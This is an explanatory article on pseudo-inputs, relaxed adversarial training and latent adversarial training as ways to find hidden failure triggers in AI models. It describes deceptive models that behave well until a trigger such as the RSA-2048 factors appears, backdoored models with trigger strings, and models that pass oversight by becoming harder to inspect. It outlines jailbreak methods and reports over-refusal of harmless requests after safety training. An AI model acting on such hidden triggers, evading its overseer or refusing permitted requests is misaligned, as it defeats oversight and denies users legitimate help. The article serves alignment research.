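# Designing pseudo-inputs: how to describe situations a model might face without constructing them

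## Why some dangerous situations can only be described

In AI safety research, a pseudo-input is a description of a situation an AI model might face, used in training when nobody can construct the situation itself. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed the idea in a 2019 post called "Worst-case guarantees". Evan Hubinger, who worked with him there, formalized it the same year in "Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment". Researchers still don't know what form the descriptions should take.

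The idea of pseudo-inputs grew out of adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. An adversary, which may be a person, a program or another model, searches for inputs on which the model fails. The developers train the model to behave well on those inputs, and then the adversary searches again. If the adversary could find every failing input, the finished model would have no failures left. But the adversary has to produce an actual input each time, and for some failures it can't, even when it can describe the failure exactly.

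### What training should guarantee

Nobody can train a model never to make a mistake. In a 2018 post on worst-case performance, Christiano therefore separated benign failures, where a model handles something new incompetently, from malign ones, where it uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. The 2019 post uses a related notion, acceptable behaviour, which Christiano defined by two conditions. The first is that users can be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and also performs well on average. The second is that requiring the model to always behave acceptably doesn't make training much harder.

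The first condition rules out a standard so low that a model could meet it and still do something disastrous. The second rules out a standard so high that only a perfect model could meet it. A model can make an honest mistake, or do nothing useful, and still behave acceptably. For example, a medical assistant may misread a scan, but it may not knowingly report a false result.

Penalising unacceptable behaviour during ordinary training helps, but it only controls the average over the training data. Suppose a model fails at random with some small fixed probability per input, and has handled *n* training inputs without a failure. Hubinger assumes that every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, and calculates that the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* inputs, during deployment, is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). After a million training inputs without a failure, the risk is about 1% over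 ten thousand deployment inputs and about one half over a million. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, so the true figures may well be lower, but the risk grows with use, and a widely used model answers a great many questions.

Even this calculation assumes that deployment resembles training, which it usually doesn't, and a model's good behaviour may depend on conditions found only in training. In 2018, Christiano illustrated the problem with aliens who breed humans to do mathematics. The aliens test only behaviour, and after some generations of selection the humans solve every problem they are given. But perhaps they do so because they believe they will die otherwise, and would act very differently at the first chance of escape. Averaging the test results would not reveal this. The same worry applies to an AI model that has acquired some aim of its own and behaves well in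 training in order to get through it.

### How far concrete inputs go

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to find out how reliable adversarial training could make a system. A language model continued passages of fiction, and a second model, a classifier, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. These injuries stood in for a catastrophe. Contractors wrote passages that the classifier wrongly accepted, sometimes using a software tool that suggested which words to change, and the team trained the classifier on those passages. Afterwards, the contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure. The time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text.

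That is real progress, but Redwood had hoped for a system with no failures that anyone could find, and its researchers later wrote that they had fallen well short. Some failures still turned up in randomly sampled text. The experiment was also a favourable case for the method, since every failure was a piece of text that a patient person could type. Christiano had already given a reason to expect trouble even here. If the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, an hour of searching turns up ten failures and a whole year only twenty-three, while new situations arise outside the laboratory faster than any training procedure can produce them.

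Better tools and more computing power can push that limit back. They help much less when the adversary cannot make the failure's trigger, which is the feature of the input that switches the model from good to bad behaviour.

### The RSA-2048 example

Christiano's example of such a trigger comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. The company RSA Security included it in a list of numbers it challenged people to factor, that is, to recover the primes. A computer can multiply two primes instantly, but recovering them from the product can be infeasible. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that problems of this sort are hard to solve, though anyone can check a solution.

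A model could scan each input for two numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048, and behave badly only if it finds them. The scan takes almost no compute. No text in the training data contains the two factors, so the model behaves well throughout training and ordinary training has nothing to correct.

Suppose an adversary understands the model perfectly and can point to the rule and explain what it does. Adversarial training still requires an input on which the model fails, and the only such inputs contain the factors of RSA-2048. The adversary can't factor the number, so it finds no failing input and the model passes. If someone publishes the factors years later and the deployed model reads them in a news story, the rule will fire and the model will fail.

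Christiano called the example silly, and nobody expects a model to learn this exact rule by accident. The example matters more if the model is deceptive, meaning it behaves well only until training ends. Such a model has a reason to prefer a trigger that no adversary can produce but that will probably occur eventually.

The public record for factoring has advanced considerably since 2019. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that an Anthropic researcher had used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit challenge number, the second record in 16 days. (The number in these names is the length in binary digits for the larger numbers and in decimal digits for some of the smaller ones.) RSA-2048 is much harder to factor than the difference in length suggests. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimated on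 1 December that it would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. This estimate extrapolates from the best known general method and doesn't account for the possibility of a better one. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, stated the next day that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat to it. If RSA-2048 were factored, a longer number could replace it in the example.

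The new record also provides a real example of what Christiano imagined. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published both prime factors on a public web page. If a model trained in August 2026 had carried the rule with RSA-896 in place of RSA-2048, an adversary would have had no practical way to build the failing input then. By the end of September, anyone could have copied it from the page, and a deployed model with web access could have come across it unprompted.

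Most triggers of this kind need no cryptography. They only require a situation that is easier to recognise than to produce, and future situations are generally like this. For example, a model might behave well until 2030. An adversary can type "2030" at the top of a document, but a capable model may also check the news, prices and software versions it mentions, and nobody today can fake those details well enough to pass. The same problem arises with a model that behaves well until it really controls a company's servers.

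### Describing instead of constructing

It seems wrong to excuse a model's dangerous behavior because the input that would trigger it is hard to construct. The research notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give the example of an AI that contains an instruction to kill all humans if it receives values that make a long logical formula true. Finding those values is hard, but one can fairly object to the instruction without finding them.

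Christiano's remedy is relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary may offer a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. For the model above, the overseer only has to understand the rule to see that it would. The model then receives a penalty, and training can remove the rule without anyone having factored the number.

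Much of the difficulty now falls on the overseer, which has to judge the model's behaviour on inputs it can't run. Christiano and Hubinger hoped to address this with amplification, which builds a more capable overseer from the model itself, for example by letting a human consult the model many times. This overseer should have at least the information the model has, including which input features the model checks for. It also has to be trustworthy, which is hard to achieve if the model it is built from is misaligned.

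The 2018 post uses a similar idea in discussing verification, which means proving that no input makes a system fail. The direct proof lists and checks every possible input, and that list grows exponentially with the length of the input. Christiano suggested widening what counts as an attack. If a model withstands a larger but simpler set of attacks, it withstands the real ones inside that set, and the proof may be far shorter. In one family of proofs, the adversary needs only a "pseudodistribution", a mathematical object that passes certain simple tests for being a probability distribution but may not be one. The drawback is that the model must also withstand added attacks that correspond to nothing real.

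### What a space of descriptions has to do

An adversary cannot be free to describe anything it likes, because that could make the model's task too hard. Hubinger reports that Christiano set two requirements for the allowed pseudo-inputs. A model must be able to avoid behaving badly on all of them without its task becoming much harder. And if the model does behave badly on one, the adversary must be able to find it easily.

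Hubinger gives "an input that contains X" as a valid pseudo-input and "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone" as an invalid one. A well-behaved model can pass the first whatever X is. If X is the factors of RSA-2048, for example, the model processes them as two long numbers and continues its task. The second description includes the failure, so for any model, the overseer must assume that the inputs have already made it want to kill everyone and then judge whether it behaves acceptably. A model with the RSA rule and a model with no hidden rule get the same verdict, so the penalty can't guide training toward a better model.

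The adversary in relaxed training doesn't have to show that any input fits its description, so a description can do harm even if a good model has no such inputs. If the adversary did have to show this, the method would again miss many of the situations that motivated it. We also can't safely assume that a good model has no such inputs, because some freakish string of text might push almost any neural network into almost any behaviour.

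It is unclear which of the two cases many pseudo-inputs belong to. One example is "an input that gives the model conclusive evidence that lying will save a thousand lives". This doesn't specify that the model behaves badly, but it gives the model a strong reason to lie, and people would disagree about whether a model that lies there has failed. It is also unsettled whether a good model can win the relaxed game at all, and *low vs high stakes alignment* allows that it may not be winnable.

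Christiano's two requirements also need a third, which one can call coverage. Every dangerous real situation must fall under at least one pseudo-input in the space that the adversary searches. Without coverage, the first two requirements could hold even if that space were empty. Every model would pass, and the adversary would miss no failing pseudo-inputs because there would be none, but the training would achieve nothing. A space made only of descriptions like "an input that contains this string" catches the RSA rule once the string is "the factors of RSA-2048", but it may miss a model that misbehaves only when it has the general impression that nobody is watching.

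It is easy to meet any two of the three requirements: full coverage, a search the adversary can manage, and a test a good model can pass. Ordinary concrete inputs give full coverage, and a good model can pass on all of them, but the adversary cannot find the one that contains the factors. Allowing every description that language can express gives full coverage and makes the search trivial, but no model can pass, because the adversary can propose "an input on which this model behaves unacceptably". A short list of harmless descriptions is easy to search and pass but covers almost nothing. Hubinger looked for a space that meets all three requirements among statements that are true or false of an input, while later work has tried changes to the model's internal activations.

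## Pseudo-inputs as statements about the input

Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* formalizes Christiano's proposal and then revises it. Christiano's version requires someone to decide which descriptions the adversary may use. Hubinger instead lets the adversary use almost any statement that is true or false of an input, and makes the penalty depend on how likely that statement is to hold in real use.

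### The first penalty

Let *X* be the set of possible inputs and *A* the set of possible actions. The model *M* takes an input from *X* and returns an action from *A*. For a language model, inputs and actions are both text.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(*M*), the amplified overseer, as a human who answers questions with access to *M*. Adv(*M*) is the pseudo-input that the adversary chooses for *M*. In this version, Amp(*M*) is also the adversary, and Adv(*M*) is its answer to the question "on which pseudo-input is *M* particularly likely to do something unacceptable?"

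The checker *C* is a second question to Amp(*M*), namely whether *M* is unacceptable on a given pseudo-input. It returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. The penalty that training tries to reduce is then

*L* = *C*(*M*, Adv(*M*)).

For the model with the RSA-2048 rule, Adv(*M*) should be "an input that contains the factors", and *C* returns 1.

If *M* is misaligned, the overseer may be too, which Hubinger calls the recursion problem. He suggests building the overseer from an older copy of *M* that the developers already trust. If a newer version needs at least *r* training steps before it could fool the old copy, then after *r* − 1 steps the developers let the old copy inspect the saved versions. The old copy uses binary search to look for the point where unacceptable behaviour began, and the developers retrain from just before that point.

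The penalty also depends on a strict rule that excludes descriptions every model fails on, such as "an input that makes *M* want to kill everyone". Hubinger doubts that anyone can write a natural rule that excludes these and still allows very general descriptions. He also doubts that the rule should be yes-or-no, since developers should care more about likely situations.

### Weighting by probability

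His revision treats a pseudo-input as a predicate, written α. For each input *x*, α(*x*) is either true or false. The checker changes as well: *C*(*M*, *x*) now means that *M* behaves unacceptably on the single input *x*. If *x* comes from the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs *M* will meet in real use, the new penalty for the adversary's chosen α is

*L* = *P*(α(*x*)) × *P*(*C*(*M*, *x*) | α(*x*)).

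The first factor is the share of deployment inputs that fit the description, and the second is the share of those inputs on which *M* fails. Nobody knows either number, so Amp(*M*) estimates both.

Whether *M* fails on a particular input is a logical fact about *M*, and probability theory has no standard way to assign probabilities to logical facts. Hubinger gets around this by asking the overseer how much it would pay for a ticket that is worth $1 if α holds and *M* fails, and is fully refunded if α doesn't hold. The break-even price serves as the second factor.

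With this weighting, the adversary may propose "an input that makes *M* want to kill everyone". The second factor is still close to 1 for every model, but the first now differs between models. It is tiny if real inputs almost never put *M* in that state, and larger if an ordinary news story could. The penalty can therefore separate good models from bad ones, which the yes-or-no version could not do. Strings that nobody will ever type get almost no weight. The overseer must still allow for attackers who search for such strings, and Hubinger notes that other AI systems might seek out situations in which a model turns deceptive.

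Christiano wanted a model that never behaves unacceptably, but a small product only shows that failures are rare. A failure rate of 0.0009 per input gives about a 59% chance of at least one failure in a thousand independent inputs. The penalty also counts a small lie and a catastrophe equally if they are equally likely. Hubinger suggests replacing the probability with an expected value, so that worse actions count for more.

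### What the product measures

Multiplying the two factors gives the probability that an input satisfies α *and* makes *M* fail. This can't exceed the total probability of failure, because it excludes failures on inputs that don't satisfy α. The two are equal when every failing input satisfies α.

Hubinger approximates the total failure rate by the largest product over all available predicates. He states in a footnote that the approximation is exact only if some predicate picks out the failing inputs and no others. One reader pointed out that this condition is too strict. If the only available predicate is "any input", the first factor is 1 and the second is the total failure rate, so the product is exact. For the approximation to be exact, the best-scoring predicate has to be true of every failing input, but it can also be true of any number of harmless ones.

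Suppose a trigger appears in 0.1% of deployment inputs and makes *M* fail 90% of the time, and *M* never fails otherwise. A perfect judge would give these scores:

| Description | Share of inputs that fit | Failure rate among them | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the trigger | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Any input | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| An input on which *M* fails | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.0009 |
| Contains the trigger, on a Tuesday | 0.00014 | 0.9 | 0.00013 |

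The Tuesday description scores about a seventh as much, assuming the trigger is equally common every day, because it leaves out the failures on the other six days. A description that is too broad is not penalized here. Similarly, if a model has several unrelated triggers, a description of one misses the failures that the others cause, unless the adversary may join descriptions with "or".

A perfect judge would already give "any input" the right score, so there would be no point in describing anything. Real judges are limited, and one that has never thought of the trigger might give "any input" a score of 0.00001. If the adversary then names the trigger, the judge can estimate how often it will appear and examine what *M* does with it, and may arrive at 0.0009, ninety times higher. (To be consistent, it must also raise its score for "any input" to at least 0.0009.) So a description helps only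 by giving a limited judge new information. "An input on which *M* fails" contains none, so the judge would score it at 0.00001 too.

Hubinger raises the same question, since with that last description the penalty is just the overseer's estimate of the overall failure rate. He gives two reasons for keeping an adversary. The adversary can bring in information, and the developers can choose the space of predicates so that it has to present that information in a form the overseer can easily check. It can also learn from its own reward, for which he suggests the second factor, the failure rate given α.

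Used alone, that reward has a loophole, because the description "an input on which *M* fails" gets the maximum reward for any model. Rewarding the whole product closes the loophole in the example above, because the uninformative description gets 0.00001 and the informative one gets 0.0009.

It doesn't stop the adversary from exploiting the judge's mistakes. The judge's estimate of the product can exceed the true failure rate, even though the true product can't, and an adversary that tries thousands of descriptions will tend to find those whose danger the judge overestimates. A good model would then be penalized for failures it doesn't have. Hubinger also sketches a stricter adversary, a theorem prover that has to prove that *M* fails on some input if α is true, and that gets a larger reward when α is more probable. The judge would then only have to estimate how probable α is, but the prover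 would need formal proofs about a large neural network.

### Estimating without samples

The usual way to estimate a failure rate is to collect inputs and run the model on them. The overseer can't do this for the pseudo-input "contains the factors of RSA-2048", because it can't produce such an input. Researchers have since tried to estimate rare failures from a model's internal workings instead.

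Hubinger replies that the overseer only needs to know whether *M* would fail on these inputs, not everything about them. He assumes that if *M* has no information about a predicate and no way to test it, that predicate won't change the probability of failure, so only the predicates *M* can test matter. Amp(*M*) has access to *M*, so it should know about those too.

This is persuasive for the RSA rule, where *M* performs a definite check that the overseer can look for, but it is too strong as a general claim. *M* may have no way of predicting which inputs it will fail on, yet "an input on which *M* fails" raises the probability of failure to 1. Less artificial predicates can also raise that probability without *M* being able to detect whether they hold. For example, a model may be unable to detect whether a con artist wrote a message, but such messages may still contain wording that misleads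 it. The reply therefore works much better for triggers that a model specifically checks for than for weaknesses it doesn't detect.

The overseer must also estimate the first factor, how often α will hold in deployment. Hubinger thinks a rough estimate will do for most predicates, as long as the overseer isn't so unsure that no model could get a low score. He thinks improving the estimate could be dangerous. If *M* has to learn more about how deployment differs from training so that Amp(*M*) can judge well, a deceptive *M* also learns more about when to misbehave.

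Another reader of the post noticed a circularity. What happens in deployment depends partly on which model the developers deploy, and that depends on the descriptions the adversary proposed in training. If proposing a situation leads to training that makes the situation less likely, the proposal becomes a worse one, but without the proposal the situation becomes likely again. The reader suggested asking what would happen if the developers stopped training and deployed the model now. This removes the circularity, but the overseer then has to reason about a deployment that will probably never happen.

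### Proposing is harder than checking

The same reader's more basic complaint was that coming up with something is usually harder than checking it, as with finding a proof and verifying one. The adversary has to come up with a dangerous situation in advance, while the model only has to react when it meets one, and may not have predicted that it would react badly. This seems to give the model a large advantage.

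After discussing it with Hubinger, the reader offered a partial answer. If a model plans to misbehave in some situation, it already contains, in a sense, a description of that situation. The RSA rule is again the clear example, since the model must somehow represent the number and what to look for. An adversary that can read the model well enough can find the trigger in it instead of having to invent one.

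The answer leaves out what Hubinger calls suboptimality alignment, where a model behaves well only because of some defect or gap in its reasoning, and would become deceptive with more time to think or more information. For example, a model might turn against its developers if it read a certain argument that nobody has written yet. The model contains no rule that mentions the argument, so the adversary can't read one off. The adversary would have to work out where the model's reasoning might lead, which could be as hard as inventing the argument. Suboptimality alignment probably doesn't include every failure that a model hasn't planned, since a meaningless string that happens to disrupt the network can cause a failure without any reasoning by the model.

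### Conditions that nothing may satisfy

An adversary that doesn't have to produce an input might name a condition that no input can meet. One could require it to prove that a suitable input exists. For RSA-2048 this is easy, because mathematicians know the number isn't prime and therefore has factors. In 2019 Hubinger gave the counterexample of a model that misbehaves when its input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew then whether a proof existed, so the adversary couldn't have met the requirement.

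Inputs have been able to meet this condition since 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis working with Anthropic's Claude model. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that five days after the release, a group including Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

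In October, an adversary that had to prove a suitable input existed could not have named this trigger. But within weeks, a deployed model could have encountered it online, as with the factors of RSA-896.

The weighted penalty handles this case better because the overseer only has to estimate how likely such an input is. In 2019 it could have given a small probability above zero. If the overseer knows that a condition is impossible, the first factor is zero, and so is the penalty. If the overseer is unsure, the penalty on a good model is small as long as the estimate is low. Hubinger's ticket shows why the first factor has to make the penalty zero for an impossible condition. When α can never hold, the buyer always gets a refund, so every price breaks even and the second factor could take any value.

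The case also shows how easily a description can be too narrow. A model is unlikely to check 17 million lines before it reacts, and may well react to any credible report that someone has proved the hypothesis. If so, the description "contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" would miss most of the failures, as the Tuesday description did.

### Where the work goes

Christiano saw building a good adversary as the most fundamental obstacle. Hubinger thinks his own version moves much of that difficulty to the overseer that estimates the probabilities. The adversary may now offer "an input on which *M* is unacceptable", which leaves the overseer to discover how *M* fails. If the adversary does more of this work, the overseer can do less, but one of them still has to do it.

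Leaving the recursion problem aside, Hubinger lists four conditions for success, where ε is the highest failure probability the developers will accept:

1. If the overseer puts the probability of failure in deployment below ε, the true probability is below ε.
2. If a model's true probability of failure is above ε, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
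4. Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a good model that the overseer is confident will fail with probability below ε.

The second and third conditions are easier to meet if the overseer starts out suspicious, because the adversary then only has to name a moderately plausible failure that the overseer can't rule out, rather than prove that *M* is dangerous. But the same suspicion makes it harder to meet the fourth condition, which Hubinger considers the most critical. Suppose ε is one in a million, and the overseer assigns a 1% failure probability to any model it can't understand. The overseer will rightly penalize a bad model it can't understand, but it will also penalize a good one. To pass, a good model has to be understandable enough for the overseer to see that it is good.

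Hubinger describes how developers can understand a model better by inspecting it with interpretability tools after training, rewarding it during training for being easy to understand, or designing its architecture to be easier to read. For pseudo-inputs, the overseer especially needs to know which conditions *M*'s good behaviour depends on, and what *M* would do in situations that nobody can construct.

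Training against the overseer's verdict can undermine this. Hubinger warns in his 2020 overview that models may learn to pass the check by becoming harder to read, without meeting the standard. When a reader raised a similar worry about the 2019 post, Hubinger answered that the check only has to work before a model becomes deceptive. He hoped to use it to enforce a simpler property that rules out deception, such as myopia, where the model doesn't choose its outputs for their later consequences. According to the reader who raised the circularity, Hubinger came to prefer inspecting a model for such a property directly, without pseudo-inputs.

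That approach depends just as much on an overseer that can see inside the model. In the 2019 post, Hubinger concluded that relaxed adversarial training should mostly work if there is a way to make a good model transparent enough for the overseer to verify it, without much loss of performance. He thought the approach was unlikely to work if there is no such way.

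## Searching over a model's internal states

An adversary can also describe a situation by changing the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. The later layers then run as they would if some other input had produced the altered activations. The change can therefore serve as a pseudo-input, meaning "some input that would put the model in this state".

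Searching over internal states saves the overseer a good deal of work, because the developers can run the remaining layers and look at the output instead of estimating it. But nobody knows which input a changed internal state corresponds to, and there may not be one. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that real inputs can't produce every possible list of activations. They see this as an advantage, because it lets training reach failures whose inputs the developers haven't found.

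### The Surgeon and the Agent

In 2022, after discussions with Hubinger and others, Adam Jermyn proposed training on such changes, which he called latent adversarial training (LAT), where "latent" means internal. The model in training is the "Agent" and the adversary is the "Surgeon". The Surgeon receives the Agent's internal state and what the Agent is about to do, and can specify changes such as "add 5 to this neuron". Training then teaches the Agent to behave well despite the change.

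The model that misbehaves when it reads the factors of RSA-2048 has to represent internally, before it chooses its output, whether the input contains them. The Surgeon can flip that value from "no" to "yes" while the model reads an ordinary message. The model then misbehaves, and training can weaken the link between the value and the misbehaviour. The Surgeon can do this without knowing the factors or what the value represents.

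To find the switch, the Surgeon can calculate how much a small increase in each activation would worsen the Agent's behaviour, then adjust the activations with the largest effect. It can also try random changes and keep the harmful ones. For language models, this is probably easier than searching for a bad input, because activations, unlike words, can be changed slightly in a useful direction. One reader doubted that it is any easier. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple program, since a capable but misaligned Surgeon could use its access to train its own aims into the Agent.

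An unrestricted Surgeon can always make the Agent fail. If the Agent should never write the word "kill", the Surgeon can change the final layer's activations until they produce "kill", regardless of what the Agent computed in earlier layers. No training could prevent this, and we learn nothing about the Agent from the failure. Allowing such a Surgeon therefore violates Christiano's requirement that a good model be able to pass.

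Jermyn therefore suggested three limits. The Surgeon may not touch the last few layers, may change only a small share of the activations in a layer (perhaps 10%), and may change them only by a bounded amount. Jermyn also suggested starting with tight limits and loosening them as the Agent improves. If the limits are too loose, the developers will notice, because the Agent will fail every time. Limits that are too tight are harder to notice, because a Surgeon that can't reach the switch finds no failures, just as it would with a good Agent.

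### The objective and one training step

Split the network at some layer. The lower layers, *f*, turn an input *x* into activations, and the upper layers, *g*, turn those into an output. The desired output is *y*, and the loss *L* measures how far the model is from producing it. LAT adds a perturbation *δ* between the two parts and looks for weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*) ],

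summed over the training examples. The inner part finds the most damaging perturbation of size at most *ε*, and the outer part finds the weights that do best against it.

Hubinger's penalty gave less weight to unlikely situations. A search over internal states instead counts a perturbation in full if its size is below *ε* and not at all otherwise, so size is a crude substitute for probability. Suppose one activation is 0 on ordinary inputs and 4 when the trigger is present, and the model has learned a rule to misbehave whenever it exceeds 3. The adversary can raise the activation enough to cause misbehavior if *ε* = 5, but not if *ε* = 2, in which case the rule survives training. Nobody knows these numbers for a real rule, and Casper and colleagues found the size of a perturbation hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

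Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, describe a typical training step. For each batch of prompts, each with a good answer and a bad one, the program computes the activations and shifts them slightly in the direction that makes the bad answer more likely. If the total shift exceeds *ε*, the program shrinks it to that limit. After 16 rounds of this, it updates the model's weights four times to make the good answer more likely than the bad one despite the shift. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the same 16 rounds, four updates and size limit.

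The search takes most of the computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that even eight rounds of search take about two-thirds of it. They cut the computation per step by about 30%, with some loss of robustness, by searching on a pruned copy of the model and training far fewer parameters.

### Training without examples of the failure

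Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT could remove failures that the developers had never seen. They first implanted trojans, which are hidden rules that link a trigger to a wrong response. Then they trained the models further on clean data that contained no triggers, using either LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations. The adversary's objective was only to make the correct answer less likely, not to produce a particular bad behaviour.

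In an image classifier, four of the eight trojan triggers were patches pasted onto the picture and four were natural features that some pictures already contained. The team measured how well each method combined accuracy on ordinary images with resistance to the trojans. LAT's improvement was 68% larger than adversarial training's, both for the patches and for 18 kinds of attack that none of the methods had trained on, but only 1.5% larger for the natural features. The natural-feature result matters most here because a trigger such as "the model really controls the servers" is more like a natural feature than a pasted patch.

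The results for text were weaker. On the injury data from Redwood's experiment, LAT's advantage was about 1%. The team then gave the chat model Llama-2-7B eight trojans, each of which made it answer a keyword with nonsense. LAT removed the same trojans better than adversarial training when the clean data came from one collection of conversations, but worse when it came from another. Under some settings, all three methods, including LAT, strengthened the trojans. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly tell which of these outcomes has occurred.

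### Aiming at a known behaviour

Developers often know what kind of behaviour they fear without knowing what would trigger it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses that knowledge in its targeted version, where the adversary looks for the perturbation that makes a specific harmful answer most likely.

They tested it on five language models in which other researchers had hidden a backdoor. Each model answered safely unless the prompt contained a secret string, and then it helped with harmful requests. The team trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without LAT, and never used the real triggers. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for four of the five:

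| Trigger | Original model, trigger present | Ordinary training, trigger present | With LAT, trigger present | With LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the RSA-2048 case. As Jermyn hoped, LAT removed most of the trigger's effect even though the adversary didn't have the trigger. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary training. But the last two columns still differ, and they would match if the triggers had no effect. Some of the gap may come from adding an odd string to the prompt, though that can hardly explain the 3.9 points for "ILoveAppleJuice".

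Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they encounter a trigger, such as a prompt indicating a certain year. That goes beyond their evidence, because the triggers they used were short fixed strings, not situations that a model has to recognize from many clues.

They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. In one attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. This worked on Llama-3-8B 49% of the time before training, 14% after ordinary refusal training, and 7% when the team also perturbed the word embeddings and four deeper layers during training. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama-2-7B, the method used less than 1/700 of the computation of a strong competing method that searches for actual text. The team could still jailbreak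 a model trained this way by hand, using a casual question about history that led up to a request for weapon instructions.

The deepest layer perturbed in these runs was layer 30, close to the output of these 32-layer models. Jermyn would probably have ruled out perturbing a layer that late. The runs also didn't limit how many activations could change, so only the limit on the size of the changes could keep the adversary from winning every time.

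Removing dangerous knowledge was harder than changing behaviour. The team trained models to forget biology and hacking material, then retrained them on two of the forgotten examples. On average this recovered 75% of the lost test performance in models trained without LAT and 60% in models trained with it, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

### What one kind of perturbation misses

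In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how LAT affects a model's internals. They compared the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce in Llama-2-7B and took the average difference as a "refusal direction". They then removed that direction from the activations at every layer and sent 520 harmful requests to three versions of the model. The original still refused 20.4% of them, a version trained with perturbed word embeddings refused 38.1%, and the LAT version refused 16.9%.

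The gap between the LAT version and the original is small enough to be chance, but LAT clearly did worse than embedding training, probably because it had concentrated refusal in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the LAT version, against about 54% in the original, so removing one direction took away more. The LAT version had trained against small perturbations at a single layer, and its robustness to those didn't protect it from removing a direction, which is a larger change made at every layer.

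Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that targeted LAT has a similar weakness, because an adversary that always pushes toward one kind of harmful answer teaches the model to resist only that kind. Their adversary instead learns 512 perturbations at once, with no target answer. It adds each perturbation at an early layer and measures the average shift this causes at a later layer, where the researchers expect the model's choice of behaviour to form. The shifts are the columns of a matrix, and the adversary maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This rewards shifts that are large, consistent across prompts and in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 score about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

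The perturbations found by this search produced recognizably different behaviour. Some made the model comply by playing a role, others by writing code or switching language. The team trained three chat models to refuse under all of these perturbations and tested them with seven kinds of jailbreak. The attack scores below average the seven results on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The other columns give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model refused.

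| Model | Attack score, original | Attack score, targeted LAT | Attack score, Chen and colleagues | Harmless refused, original | Harmless refused, targeted LAT | Harmless refused, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

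The largest improvement was against an attack that disguises requests as code. On Qwen, targeted LAT had lowered this attack's score from 23.3 to 19.9, and the new method lowered it to 6.3. An attack that repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the model's answers remained the most effective on Qwen and Mistral, scoring above 11 on both. Qwen's average on academic tests fell from 79.4 to 76.8. All three models refused more harmless requests than before, and the true increase may be larger than the table shows because the training data included other prompts from the same over-refusal test.

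In another run on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar perturbations protected the model just as well as all 512 did. So the variety of the pseudo-inputs seems to matter more for coverage than their number.

Merzouk and colleagues used training data less closely related to the failures they wanted to prevent. They used only 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and trained the model to disagree with them while the adversary pushed it to agree. After this training, jailbreaks of Qwen3-8B almost never worked, although the training data contained no harmful requests. On a hard over-refusal test, the original model refused 53% of harmless requests, the new version 66%, and a version trained with standard LAT 99%.

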